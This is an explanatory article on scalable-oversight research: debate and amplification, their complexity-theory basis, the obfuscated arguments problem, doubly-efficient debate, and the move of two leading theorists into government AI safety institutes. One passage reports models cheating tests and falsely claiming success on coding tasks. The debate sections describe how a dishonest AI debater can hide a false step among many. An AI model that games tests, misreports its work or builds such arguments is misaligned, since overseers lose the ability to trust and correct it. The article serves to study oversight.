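# Debate and scalable-oversight theorists in government AI safety institutes

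## Scalable oversight, complexity theory and AI safety institutes

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on methods that let people judge or train AI systems on tasks too hard or too long for people to check directly. Its two best-known methods, debate and amplification, date from 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who rewards the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating sub-questions to copies of an AI, which then learns to imitate the result. The researchers who developed these methods borrowed much of their reasoning from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems.

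Some of those researchers later went to work for governments. Geoffrey Irving was the lead author of the paper that proposed debate while at OpenAI, and he developed the theory further at Google DeepMind. He then joined the UK's AI Safety Institute and became its chief scientist. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate paper and lead author of the one on amplification, ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit for theoretical research. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

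Scalable-oversight theory yields no product or test result, and someone has to pay for years of it before anyone knows whether the money was well spent. Companies, government institutes and nonprofits have each funded some. There is now some evidence on whether a government body protects such work better than a company or nonprofit does. The UK institute built a research programme on debate, and in 2026 its leading theorists left to found a nonprofit.

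### A report that nobody can check

Suppose an AI system gives a researcher a report several hundred pages long. It describes two hundred experiments, most of them run by other AI systems, and concludes that the company's next model is safe to release. The researcher has a day to approve the report or send it back. Her decision also feeds into training, in which developers adjust a system to make outputs that people approved more likely and outputs they rejected less likely. She has time to rerun one experiment and read forty pages carefully, but not to check the whole report, and the system that wrote it may know more about the subject than she does.

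Reading a random sample of a long argument isn't enough to check it, because one bad step can invalidate the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

Rewarding an AI for whatever looks right makes its mistakes harder to catch over time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by four researchers at the UK institute, including Irving, considers almost exactly this case. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining mistakes cluster where human judgement is weakest, even if the system has no hidden aims. Some may also be mistakes that no human colleague would make, so nobody thinks to look for them. In the paper's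 example, an AI names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. A report can also be wrong even if every experiment in it is right. If all two hundred experiments rest on the same assumption, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, and a reader who counts them as independent will be far too confident.

Bowkis and colleagues mostly rely on argument, not measurement. The figures they cite show that models misreport their work, which is a weaker point. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They grant that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. One could also object that science has always been full of undetected errors and has corrected them by carrying on. They accept this for physics, but answer that in AI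 safety the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous system.

Definitions of scalable oversight have stressed either the length of AI output or its difficulty, which are separate problems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who worried about how to spend limited human attention. A 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and colleagues concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin and colleagues expect human attention to run short long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher has described having to ask a second copy of a model to read the first one's output.

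They also found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so this is weak evidence that none do. But it means that outsiders' knowledge of debate comes from theorems and modest-scale experiments.

### Easy to solve, easy to check

Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied situations like the researcher's, in which a weak checker faces a strong and untrusted worker. Their vocabulary starts with the decision problem, a yes-or-no question that can be asked of any input of a certain kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of whether a given number is prime. A road map is a more useful example here because it can illustrate all the other terms too.

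In this example, one-way roads link five towns, running from Ash to Birch, Birch to Cedar, Cedar to Dale and Dale to Elm. A short cut runs straight from Ash to Elm.

To decide whether a driver can get from one town to another, a computer can mark every town that a road from the first town reaches, then every town that a road from those reaches, and stop when it finds no new ones. On a map with *n* towns, this takes at most about *n*² steps. Complexity theorists say this method runs in polynomial time, meaning that a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³, limits the number of steps. They call the class of problems with a polynomial-time method P, and they treat it as the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently. If the work instead grows exponentially, each added town might double it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*,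 compares the difference between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He admits that the boundary is crude, since a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless. Theorists keep it because in practice polynomial methods have mostly turned out to be the usable ones.

Another problem is whether some route visits every town exactly once. In the five-town example, the route Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dale, Elm does. With five hundred towns, there are more possible orders than any computer could try, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works on every map. But a proposed route is easy to check by following the roads and ticking off the towns. NP is the class of problems like this one, where a "yes" answer has evidence that is easy to check, even if it is hard to find. Aaronson's everyday examples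 are Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything outside P, though nearly all complexity theorists assume that it does.

The third question is whether the first player can force a win in a game played on the map. Two players share one car, which starts in Ash. They take turns driving it down a single road to a town it has not yet visited, and a player who cannot move loses. On this map the first player can force a win by taking the short cut to Elm, which has no roads out, so her opponent cannot move. If she drives to Birch instead, she loses, because the car must then go to Cedar, Dale and Elm, where she is the one who cannot move.

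On a large map, nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would show in general which player can win. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, and the possibilities multiply with each turn. But a computer can search them all with little memory. It plays out one line of the game to its end, backs up a move and tries the next, and it only has to remember the line it is on. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. Everything in NP is also in PSPACE, and the car game is among the hardest problems in the class, along with Hex on a board of any size.

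In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) apply these classes to AI training, with a person in place of the theory's fast algorithm. Tasks a person can do herself correspond to P, and an AI can learn them by imitation. Tasks she can't do but can recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, correspond to NP, and an AI can learn them from her approval. The research report belongs to neither group, because it may have a flaw too subtle for her to see. A second AI might point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so on, as in the car game. The three researchers propose debate for tasks like this. They stress that the complexity classes are an analogy and that experiments are needed to find out whether it holds for real people.

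### Provers, verifiers and a human oracle

In this theory, a prover is an untrusted party with great computing power, and a verifier is a trustworthy party limited to polynomial time. In their simplest exchange, described above, the prover gives the verifier a route, and the verifier follows it on the map.

Verifiers can do much better if they may ask questions. Aaronson explains how with the wizard Merlin as prover and King Arthur as verifier, and his example can be told with road maps. Arthur has two maps with the names of the towns rubbed out, and Merlin insists that they show different networks. Comparing every possible matching of towns would take Arthur longer than the universe will last. Instead, he secretly picks one of the maps, redraws it with the towns shuffled, and asks Merlin which map it came from. If the networks differ, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same, he has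 to guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. So if Merlin answers correctly in twenty rounds, Arthur can be almost certain that the networks differ, which he could not have worked out himself. The method only works if Merlin cannot see what Arthur is doing while he draws.

In 1992 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier who can question a single untrusted prover can settle any problem in PSPACE, including who wins the car game on a map of any size. Theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. It seems at first to solve the oversight problem, with the AI as the prover and the researcher as the verifier.

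Shamir's method needs the rules of the problem written out in full, so that the verifier can turn them into algebra. No such rules exist for the research report, and one can only ask a competent person whether an experiment supports a claim. Theorists represent such a source of answers as an oracle, a box that answers yes or no in a single step and can't be inspected. If the map showed the towns but no roads, and one had to telephone a local guide to learn whether a road was open, the guide would be the oracle.

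Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle and point out that IP = PSPACE is false in general when a problem involves an oracle. They therefore use two provers who argue against each other. Under conditions they set out, this again lets a verifier check long computations, with only a few oracle queries.

In their model, a question to the oracle takes human time only when the verifier asks it, because a real person then has to read something and answer. The human labour that the method needs is therefore measured by the number of questions the verifier asks. When an AI prover consults the oracle, this stands for the AI predicting what a person would say, based on what it learned in training. They also allow for an oracle that answers the same question differently on different occasions, as people do.

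The model cannot represent an oracle that is reliably wrong, because it defines correctness as agreement with the oracle. If the researcher always misjudges a certain kind of experiment, the report will be wrong even though every theorem holds. *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's agenda for outside researchers, lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate. It argues that the theory is still worth doing because proofs can establish when an oversight method works, when it cannot work, and how large its errors can get.

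### Two institutes built to test models

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, mainly by testing the most capable models. The first two were created within days of each other in autumn 2023.

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up in April 2023 with £100 million. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced the institute on 26 October and that the government was publishing its functions that day, 2 November, as Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains that the institute was needed because companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, no outsider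 could verify the results, and tests that touched on national security needed knowledge that only governments had. The institute would evaluate models, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

Ministers were hardly thinking of theory. Donelan's foreword promised to move the discussion "from the speculative and philosophical" towards the scientific and empirical. The paper's examples of research included tools for regulators, better evaluations and ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants create, and none of them concerned debate or complexity theory. The paper still left room for such work, since it committed the institute to research that academia and industry could not or did not take up.

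The AI Safety Institute said in its third progress report, in early 2024, that it had begun to test advanced systems before their release and had 23 technical researchers. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in the institute's fourth report (2024) that the whole department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023.

The government set up the institute through a policy paper rather than an Act of Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its access to unreleased models began with a voluntary pledge by the companies. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of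 use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute, which has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025, started inside the science department, but its GOV.UK page now lists it under the Cabinet Office.

The American institute dates from the same week as the summit, just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would support the department's duties under the order. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its tasks suited NIST, since it was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers.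 Christiano's career had been largely in theory, but his role, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, was to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", above all for capabilities that bear on national security.

An executive order is a less secure basis than a statute because the next president can revoke it. Congress has been slow to pass a statute for the body, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In February 2026, Senator Todd Young's office announced a Senate bill that would authorise it, in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). That June the House science committee voted unanimously for its own bill, with $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced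 by House Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. The AI Security Institute in London, which also has no statute, reports £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff.

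## 2018 to 2023: Debate, amplification and the problem of obfuscated arguments

OpenAI funded the first work on both amplification and debate, and its researchers published both proposals in 2018. They arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better.

### Delegating to copies

A person who can't answer a question alone can often answer it with a few assistants. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train an AI on such a team's answers. The person splits a question into sub-questions, gives each one to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer without splitting up the question. Copies of the improved model are the assistants in the next round, so the team can answer slightly harder questions.

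"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" uses the choice between two designs for a city's transit system as its main example. A model that learned to copy people's opinions would also copy their mistakes, and it would take ten years to see how well a design worked. So the person asks three smaller questions: which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each.

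The cost question is still too big, so whoever takes it splits it again, into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. Answering the construction question means finding similar projects, looking up their costs and working out how this one differs. Suppose the first design would cost £2 billion to build and the second £3 billion, but the first would cost £20 million a year more to run. Over thirty years the extra running costs come to £600 million, so the first design is cheaper by at least £400 million. The person at the top can then weigh that saving against the second design's better service to the suburbs. That is a value judgement, and Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn such judgements along with the facts.

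In each round the person splits a question only once, and the copies answer the parts from what they learned in earlier rounds, so nobody ever works through the whole tree of questions. At first the copies produce nonsense, so the person answers the easiest questions without them, and the model learns those answers. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and then produces the training data.

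In one of the experiments, the model sees a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and has to say where a given number ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The questioner can look up a single application, and otherwise knows only that, for example, applying the rule eight times is the same as applying it four times and then four more. Without help, the questioner can manage two or three applications. Once the model has learned those, the questioner can reach seven by asking the model twice. Further rounds of learning reach 15, then 31, then 63.

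The other four tasks were just as abstract, and included finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. On all five, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computing. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question. That is encouraging if human time is scarce, but a short hand-written program split the questions in these experiments, and no humans were involved. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results gave no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

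### A game with two answers

In amplification a person has to think of the right sub-questions, while in debate an opponent looks for them. Irving and colleagues considered this an advantage of debate when a question has so many possible sub-questions that no person could pick the useful ones.

The debate game starts with a question. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each give an answer, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, so neither gains by helping the other. After training, the developers can use the model's first answer without running the debate.

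In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. The judge doesn't know whether anywhere is better, so Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob says an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure after each of these statements and been wrong. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

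The two debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. A debater who abandons an answer for a new one loses. If Alice had replied to Bob by switching to Hawaii, she would have admitted that Alaska was not the best answer. A short debate can therefore stand in for a very large argument, provided that both sides choose their best points. Irving and colleagues rested the whole proposal on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They said that experiments would have to determine whether this was true for any real subject.

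### Why a reply to every move reaches PSPACE

To analyze debate theoretically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast program. On its own, the program can answer only the questions in P. If Alice can show it one piece of evidence, it can also confirm a "yes" answer to any question in NP.

Nobody knows of such evidence for the car game, in which two players take turns driving one car to towns it hasn't yet visited. To prove that the first player can force a win, Alice would have to show a good first move, a good answer to each of Bob's possible replies, a good answer to each of his replies to that, and so on to the end. But the judge doesn't need to see all of that. Alice claims that the first player can win, Bob denies it, and they play the game with Alice going first. Whoever is right has a good answer to everything the other can do, so the judge only has to check that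 both sides followed the rules and see who got stuck.

Each extra turn adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply" to the claims that the judge can settle. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, those claims make up exactly the class PSPACE. These debates can settle every PSPACE problem because, by a standard textbook result, each one can be rewritten as a claim of this alternating form. The memory argument from the car game rules out anything outside PSPACE.

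Irving and colleagues also gave a non-game example, counting the prime numbers in a range. There are six up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows that only 11 and 13 lie in the upper half, so he challenges that half. Alice claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second claim. She then has to put one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. When Bob challenges the last pair, she is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge can check that 15 is divisible by 3, so Alice loses.

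One half of the range must contain Alice's error, wherever she hides it. The debate takes four splits for numbers up to 16 and about forty for numbers up to a trillion, while the judge still does some addition and tests a single number. The method also works for a long computer simulation if each stage is small enough to write down. Alice states what the simulation looked like halfway through, Bob picks the half that is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step.

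In theory, amplification is as powerful as debate, since splitting questions into sub-questions over many levels also solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. But debate needs fewer levels for some questions. If a person can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate finds the best one in two moves, while amplification needs more levels as the list of destinations grows.

This depends on Bob always knowing which half is wrong. In the theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

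### A judge who sees six pixels

In 2018 no AI system could hold a serious argument in English, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few pixels picked at random from the inked part of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

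Two debaters could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge then decided which of the two digits fitted better. The debaters were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move. The researchers played the game nine times per image, once for each wrong digit, and counted the liar as the winner if it won any of the nine games.

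| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | After a debate, liar names its digit first | After a debate, liar free to change its story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Making the liar commit in advance accounted for most of the gain with four pixels and about half of it with six. In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a line.

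The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel, and they could run the judge as often as they liked while planning. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect debaters can do with evidence that nobody can fake, which is very different from arguing in words about a research report. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. In informal play, they found that lying was extremely hard once the players knew the game.

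### Physics questions and cross-examination

OpenAI next tested debate with people playing all the parts. In the second half of 2019, a team whose main researchers were Beth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving hired people to debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. *Writeup*, a February 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains the reasoning. A physicist paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has an incentive to be lazy and wrong. An AI that knows more physics than its trainers is in the same position, so rules that made human experts honest might also work for AI.

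The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

Free-form debates fell well short of that, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater would steer the conversation away from the weak part of their case by pretending not to understand a question or by asking one of their own. The team therefore made the debates more rigid. Each side had to set out a few short claims, the other side objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one of those objections. The winner of the last, narrowest round won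 the debate.

This exposed a subtler trick. A dishonest debater might argue that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does push aside more water than before, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and air together, pushing aside more water would make the tub overflow, but it doesn't push aside any more than before. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack, and it was hard to explain this to a judge in 250 characters.

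The team's remedy was cross-examination. An honest debater may question a copy of its opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. Here it would ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy has no record of later attacks, so it can't choose whichever meaning defends the step under attack. If several copies give the same answer, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If their answers differ, it quotes them to the judge. People can't be copied, so whenever an answer was unexpected, the human debaters rewound the debate, settled what the words meant and continued from there.

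In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. Debaters can split a long computation in half only if Alice can write down its state at the midpoint. If that state is too long for the judge to read, she has to be vague, and Bob can't tell which half to attack. With cross-examination, he can ask earlier copies of Alice about any single detail of the midpoint, which in effect forces her to settle every detail before the debate starts. Barnes and colleagues showed that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that may be exponentially long. They were unsure whether debaters would train well this way, since the game rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing perfectly with its own copies.

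By the end of 2019 they had run into another problem, which cross-examination didn't solve. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one jet went further, and she couldn't find the mistake in that argument.

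### The liar who doesn't know where the lie is

After another year of debates, the team was convinced that this was not a one-off. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a false argument out of so many steps that nobody, including the debater, knows which step is wrong. They found they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

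Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers got by multiplying two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself, and the honest debater says it does. A quick, provably reliable test shows that the number isn't prime, although the test doesn't reveal the factors.

The dishonest debater picks a large number X and argues first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, then that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but has no idea which. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that.

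So the honest debater guesses, and the liar splits the chosen range in two in the same way. After twenty rounds they are arguing about one range out of about a million, and at most two of those ranges contain a factor. The liar's claim that this range contains none is almost certainly true. If they go on until the range holds a single number, the judge will almost certainly find that it isn't a factor, and the liar will win.

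The judge can't simply punish debaters for arguments of this sort, because the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest one. It can say that the proof behind the primality test contains a mistake somewhere, though it can't say where. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one debater vouches for and the other says probably contains an error. Every step of the honest argument will pass a check, but so will almost every step of the dishonest one. The judge can tell them apart only by checking a large share of the steps, which leaves little point in holding a debate.

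Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than the factors of a 617-digit number, so the liar's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one. They worried that the physics arguments contained no similar clue.

They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. A debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. The first step is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one step is false, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then defend each step in the same way with a new statement, which makes four steps, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and each has about a 0.1%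 chance of being the false one.

Honest arguments about physics can be just as long and fragile. The team wrote out one pair of honest arguments, and each already had around thirty claims when it was less than half complete. Where the two sides finally disagreed, the widest gap between them was about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect.

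Debaters with limited computing power lose nearly everything that the 2018 theorem promised. Barnes and Christiano wrote that if debaters are restricted to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. For problems in MA, Merlin sends one written proof and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using some coin flips. MA is little more than NP, for which the judge needs only one proof and no opponent.

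They argued that this would matter outside mathematics, because an expert's reason for believing something often can't be broken into steps that a layperson can check. An engineer may be rightly 90% sure that a bridge is sound because of years of experience. Explaining why to someone without that experience might take thousands of steps, and the engineer might not be able to find a mistake in them.

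The problem has been influential, but the evidence for it is thin. It came from one small team working on one kind of question, and the people who built the obfuscated arguments also judged their flaws too hard to find. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The logical recipe for such arguments doesn't depend on these experiments, but it doesn't show how often real arguments could follow it. The team expected amplification to have the same problem, because a person might split a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and nobody could tell the result from a good answer without checking the whole tree of sub-questions.

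Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward, which were to find either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without debating each case. They thought theory or experiments with AI models would help more with this than further debates between people.

### Writing the whole argument down

The group didn't stay together at OpenAI. Barnes was still a researcher there in April 2021, when she appeared on the podcast AXRP (2021). She had earlier been a research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist. By the end of 2022 Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, his nonprofit. Irving went to DeepMind, which had become Google DeepMind by the time it funded the next theorem about debate.

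Barnes and Christiano's readers had already suggested a way around obfuscated arguments. If both debaters had to write out their whole argument at the start, an honest debater could search its opponent's text for the mistake. The reply in the discussion was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write out.

In November 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving's fellow DeepMind researcher Georgios Piliouras, proved a theorem based on a version of this idea. They call the method doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must ask people only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is.

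The simplest version uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge asks a person about that step alone. A sound argument has no bad step for Bob to name, and he can find the bad step in an unsound one by reading it in order, which takes him about as long as it took Alice to write it. The liar in the factoring example would have to write out a check for every range of possible factors, and there are far too many ranges to fit in any debate.

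For an argument of *T* steps, each debater does on the order of *T* log *T* work, while the judge's work grows only with log *T* and the length of a single question. A contract ten times longer therefore requires about ten times as much work from the debaters and hardly any more from the judge. In a version without cross-examination, Bob repeatedly picks the faulty half of the computation, as in the 2018 paper, and the judge's work also grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

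Brown-Cohen and colleagues then addressed cases where people disagree. In their example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn must exclude badly flawed studies. Alice excludes one study and claims that three-quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three-quarters. Otherwise, Bob wins.

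When each step of a long argument involves chance, a liar has another way to cheat, a problem Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 but did not solve. The liar could pick an individually plausible outcome at each step and reach a conclusion that is very unlikely overall. In the new protocol, Alice and Bob each contribute a random number to every step, and their sum decides the outcome. Neither can rig the result, because each asks an independent copy of the other for its number.

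The guarantee holds only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small errors in people's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the chance of a "yes" from the human judges shifts by one percentage point at every step, the chance of the final answer being "yes" may shift by at most about *K* points. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of *K* but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* equal to 1, the judge would have to collect more than eight million answers about the one disputed step. Constants in proofs of this kind are often far larger than necessary, so this probably overstates what a real system would need, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the number would be practical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of the result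 in Lean, a proof-checking program.

In exchange for these advantages, doubly-efficient debate covers a much smaller class of problems. It works only for questions that a person could have settled by reading the entire argument, given enough time, though it saves that person nearly all of the reading. To count the primes up to a trillion, Alice would have to write down a check for each of the trillion numbers, whereas the 2018 version took forty exchanges.

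In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) apply this to software. An AI that proposed a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. Under the older rules, it could have waited for a criticism and explained only the part in question. The extra writing may not be possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, points out that an AI may reach an answer in a fairly short computation whose human-readable version is too long for it to produce.

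The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict exactly how people would answer any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspected that this overestimates AI systems, and asked whether approximate predictions would be enough. They also left open whether some intermediate approach would let an honest debater always win with little computation, without anyone writing out the full argument. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the first real progress on that question to prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025 for arguments that survive small errors in their sub-claims. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover with no opponent.

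## 2023 to 2024: Irving and Christiano take government posts

Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023, a month after he and his colleagues published their theorem on doubly-efficient debate. He started work at the UK institute as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. Christiano joined the American institute the same month. Of the three people who had proposed debate in 2018, only Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still worked for an AI company.

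### Why Irving left DeepMind

Ian Hogarth (2024) announced Irving's appointment in February in *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's third progress report, and introduced him as "best known for debate". When Hogarth was recruiting in July 2023, one candidate had told him that the government might get some good people but doubted it would ever get someone like Irving.

The institute had no obvious work for a debate theorist. It was building tests of whether AI models help people make weapons or hack computers, how they affect society, whether they can act without human help, and how well their safeguards hold up. Hogarth also promised foundational research, but described it only as a way to develop more tools for measuring AI systems and their risks. Before accepting the job, Irving asked what he would do there if other people were already handling evaluations. Someone asked him what he thought,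 and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard.

In his 2024 essay *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for the move. One was that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI. He was hopeful that many safety methods would eventually work, but each still had to pass some conceptual or experimental test before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the obstacles for years. Debate fits this description, since Barnes and Christiano had reported the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and the 2023 theorem avoided it only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

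Irving thought that most people at AI companies meant well but that competition constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. Governments could help the companies slow down together, which would allow any extra time that good methods need. He wrote that it is easier to avoid risky actions when there are many safe and useful ones to choose from, and that the institute could add to them. A company that must either release a model now or lose customers to a rival will probably release it. If its rivals have all promised to run the same tests first, it can wait for the results. In his first few days, Irving helped draft the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and travelled there with the British delegation.

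His other reason was that very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so he expected to make more difference at the institute than on a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He accepted that it would be bad if every safety researcher made the same move.

Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety research inside a company tends to speed up AI development too, because a more reliable model is a better product. He thought the benefits often outweighed this drawback, but he had been uneasy relying on that argument every day.

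Irving later wrote that when he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He has since changed his mind about how much of that research can be done outside companies. The institute's research on debate therefore began as a by-product of a job he had taken for other reasons.

### Safety cases

At first Irving spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, the risk that people could no longer stop or correct an AI system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), explaining that aviation and nuclear power already rely on them.

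In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which sets out how a company could argue that its model won't help people with hacking. To show that a new model wouldn't help anyone attack a power grid, for example, a company could list the skills an attacker would need, test the model for each of them and report that it failed every test. The company would also have to argue that the tests covered the right skills, and that a determined user couldn't get better results from the model than the testers did. The institute called the template a proof of concept. A full safety case would also have to cover the people involved, such as whether the company's staff had the right knowledge and training.

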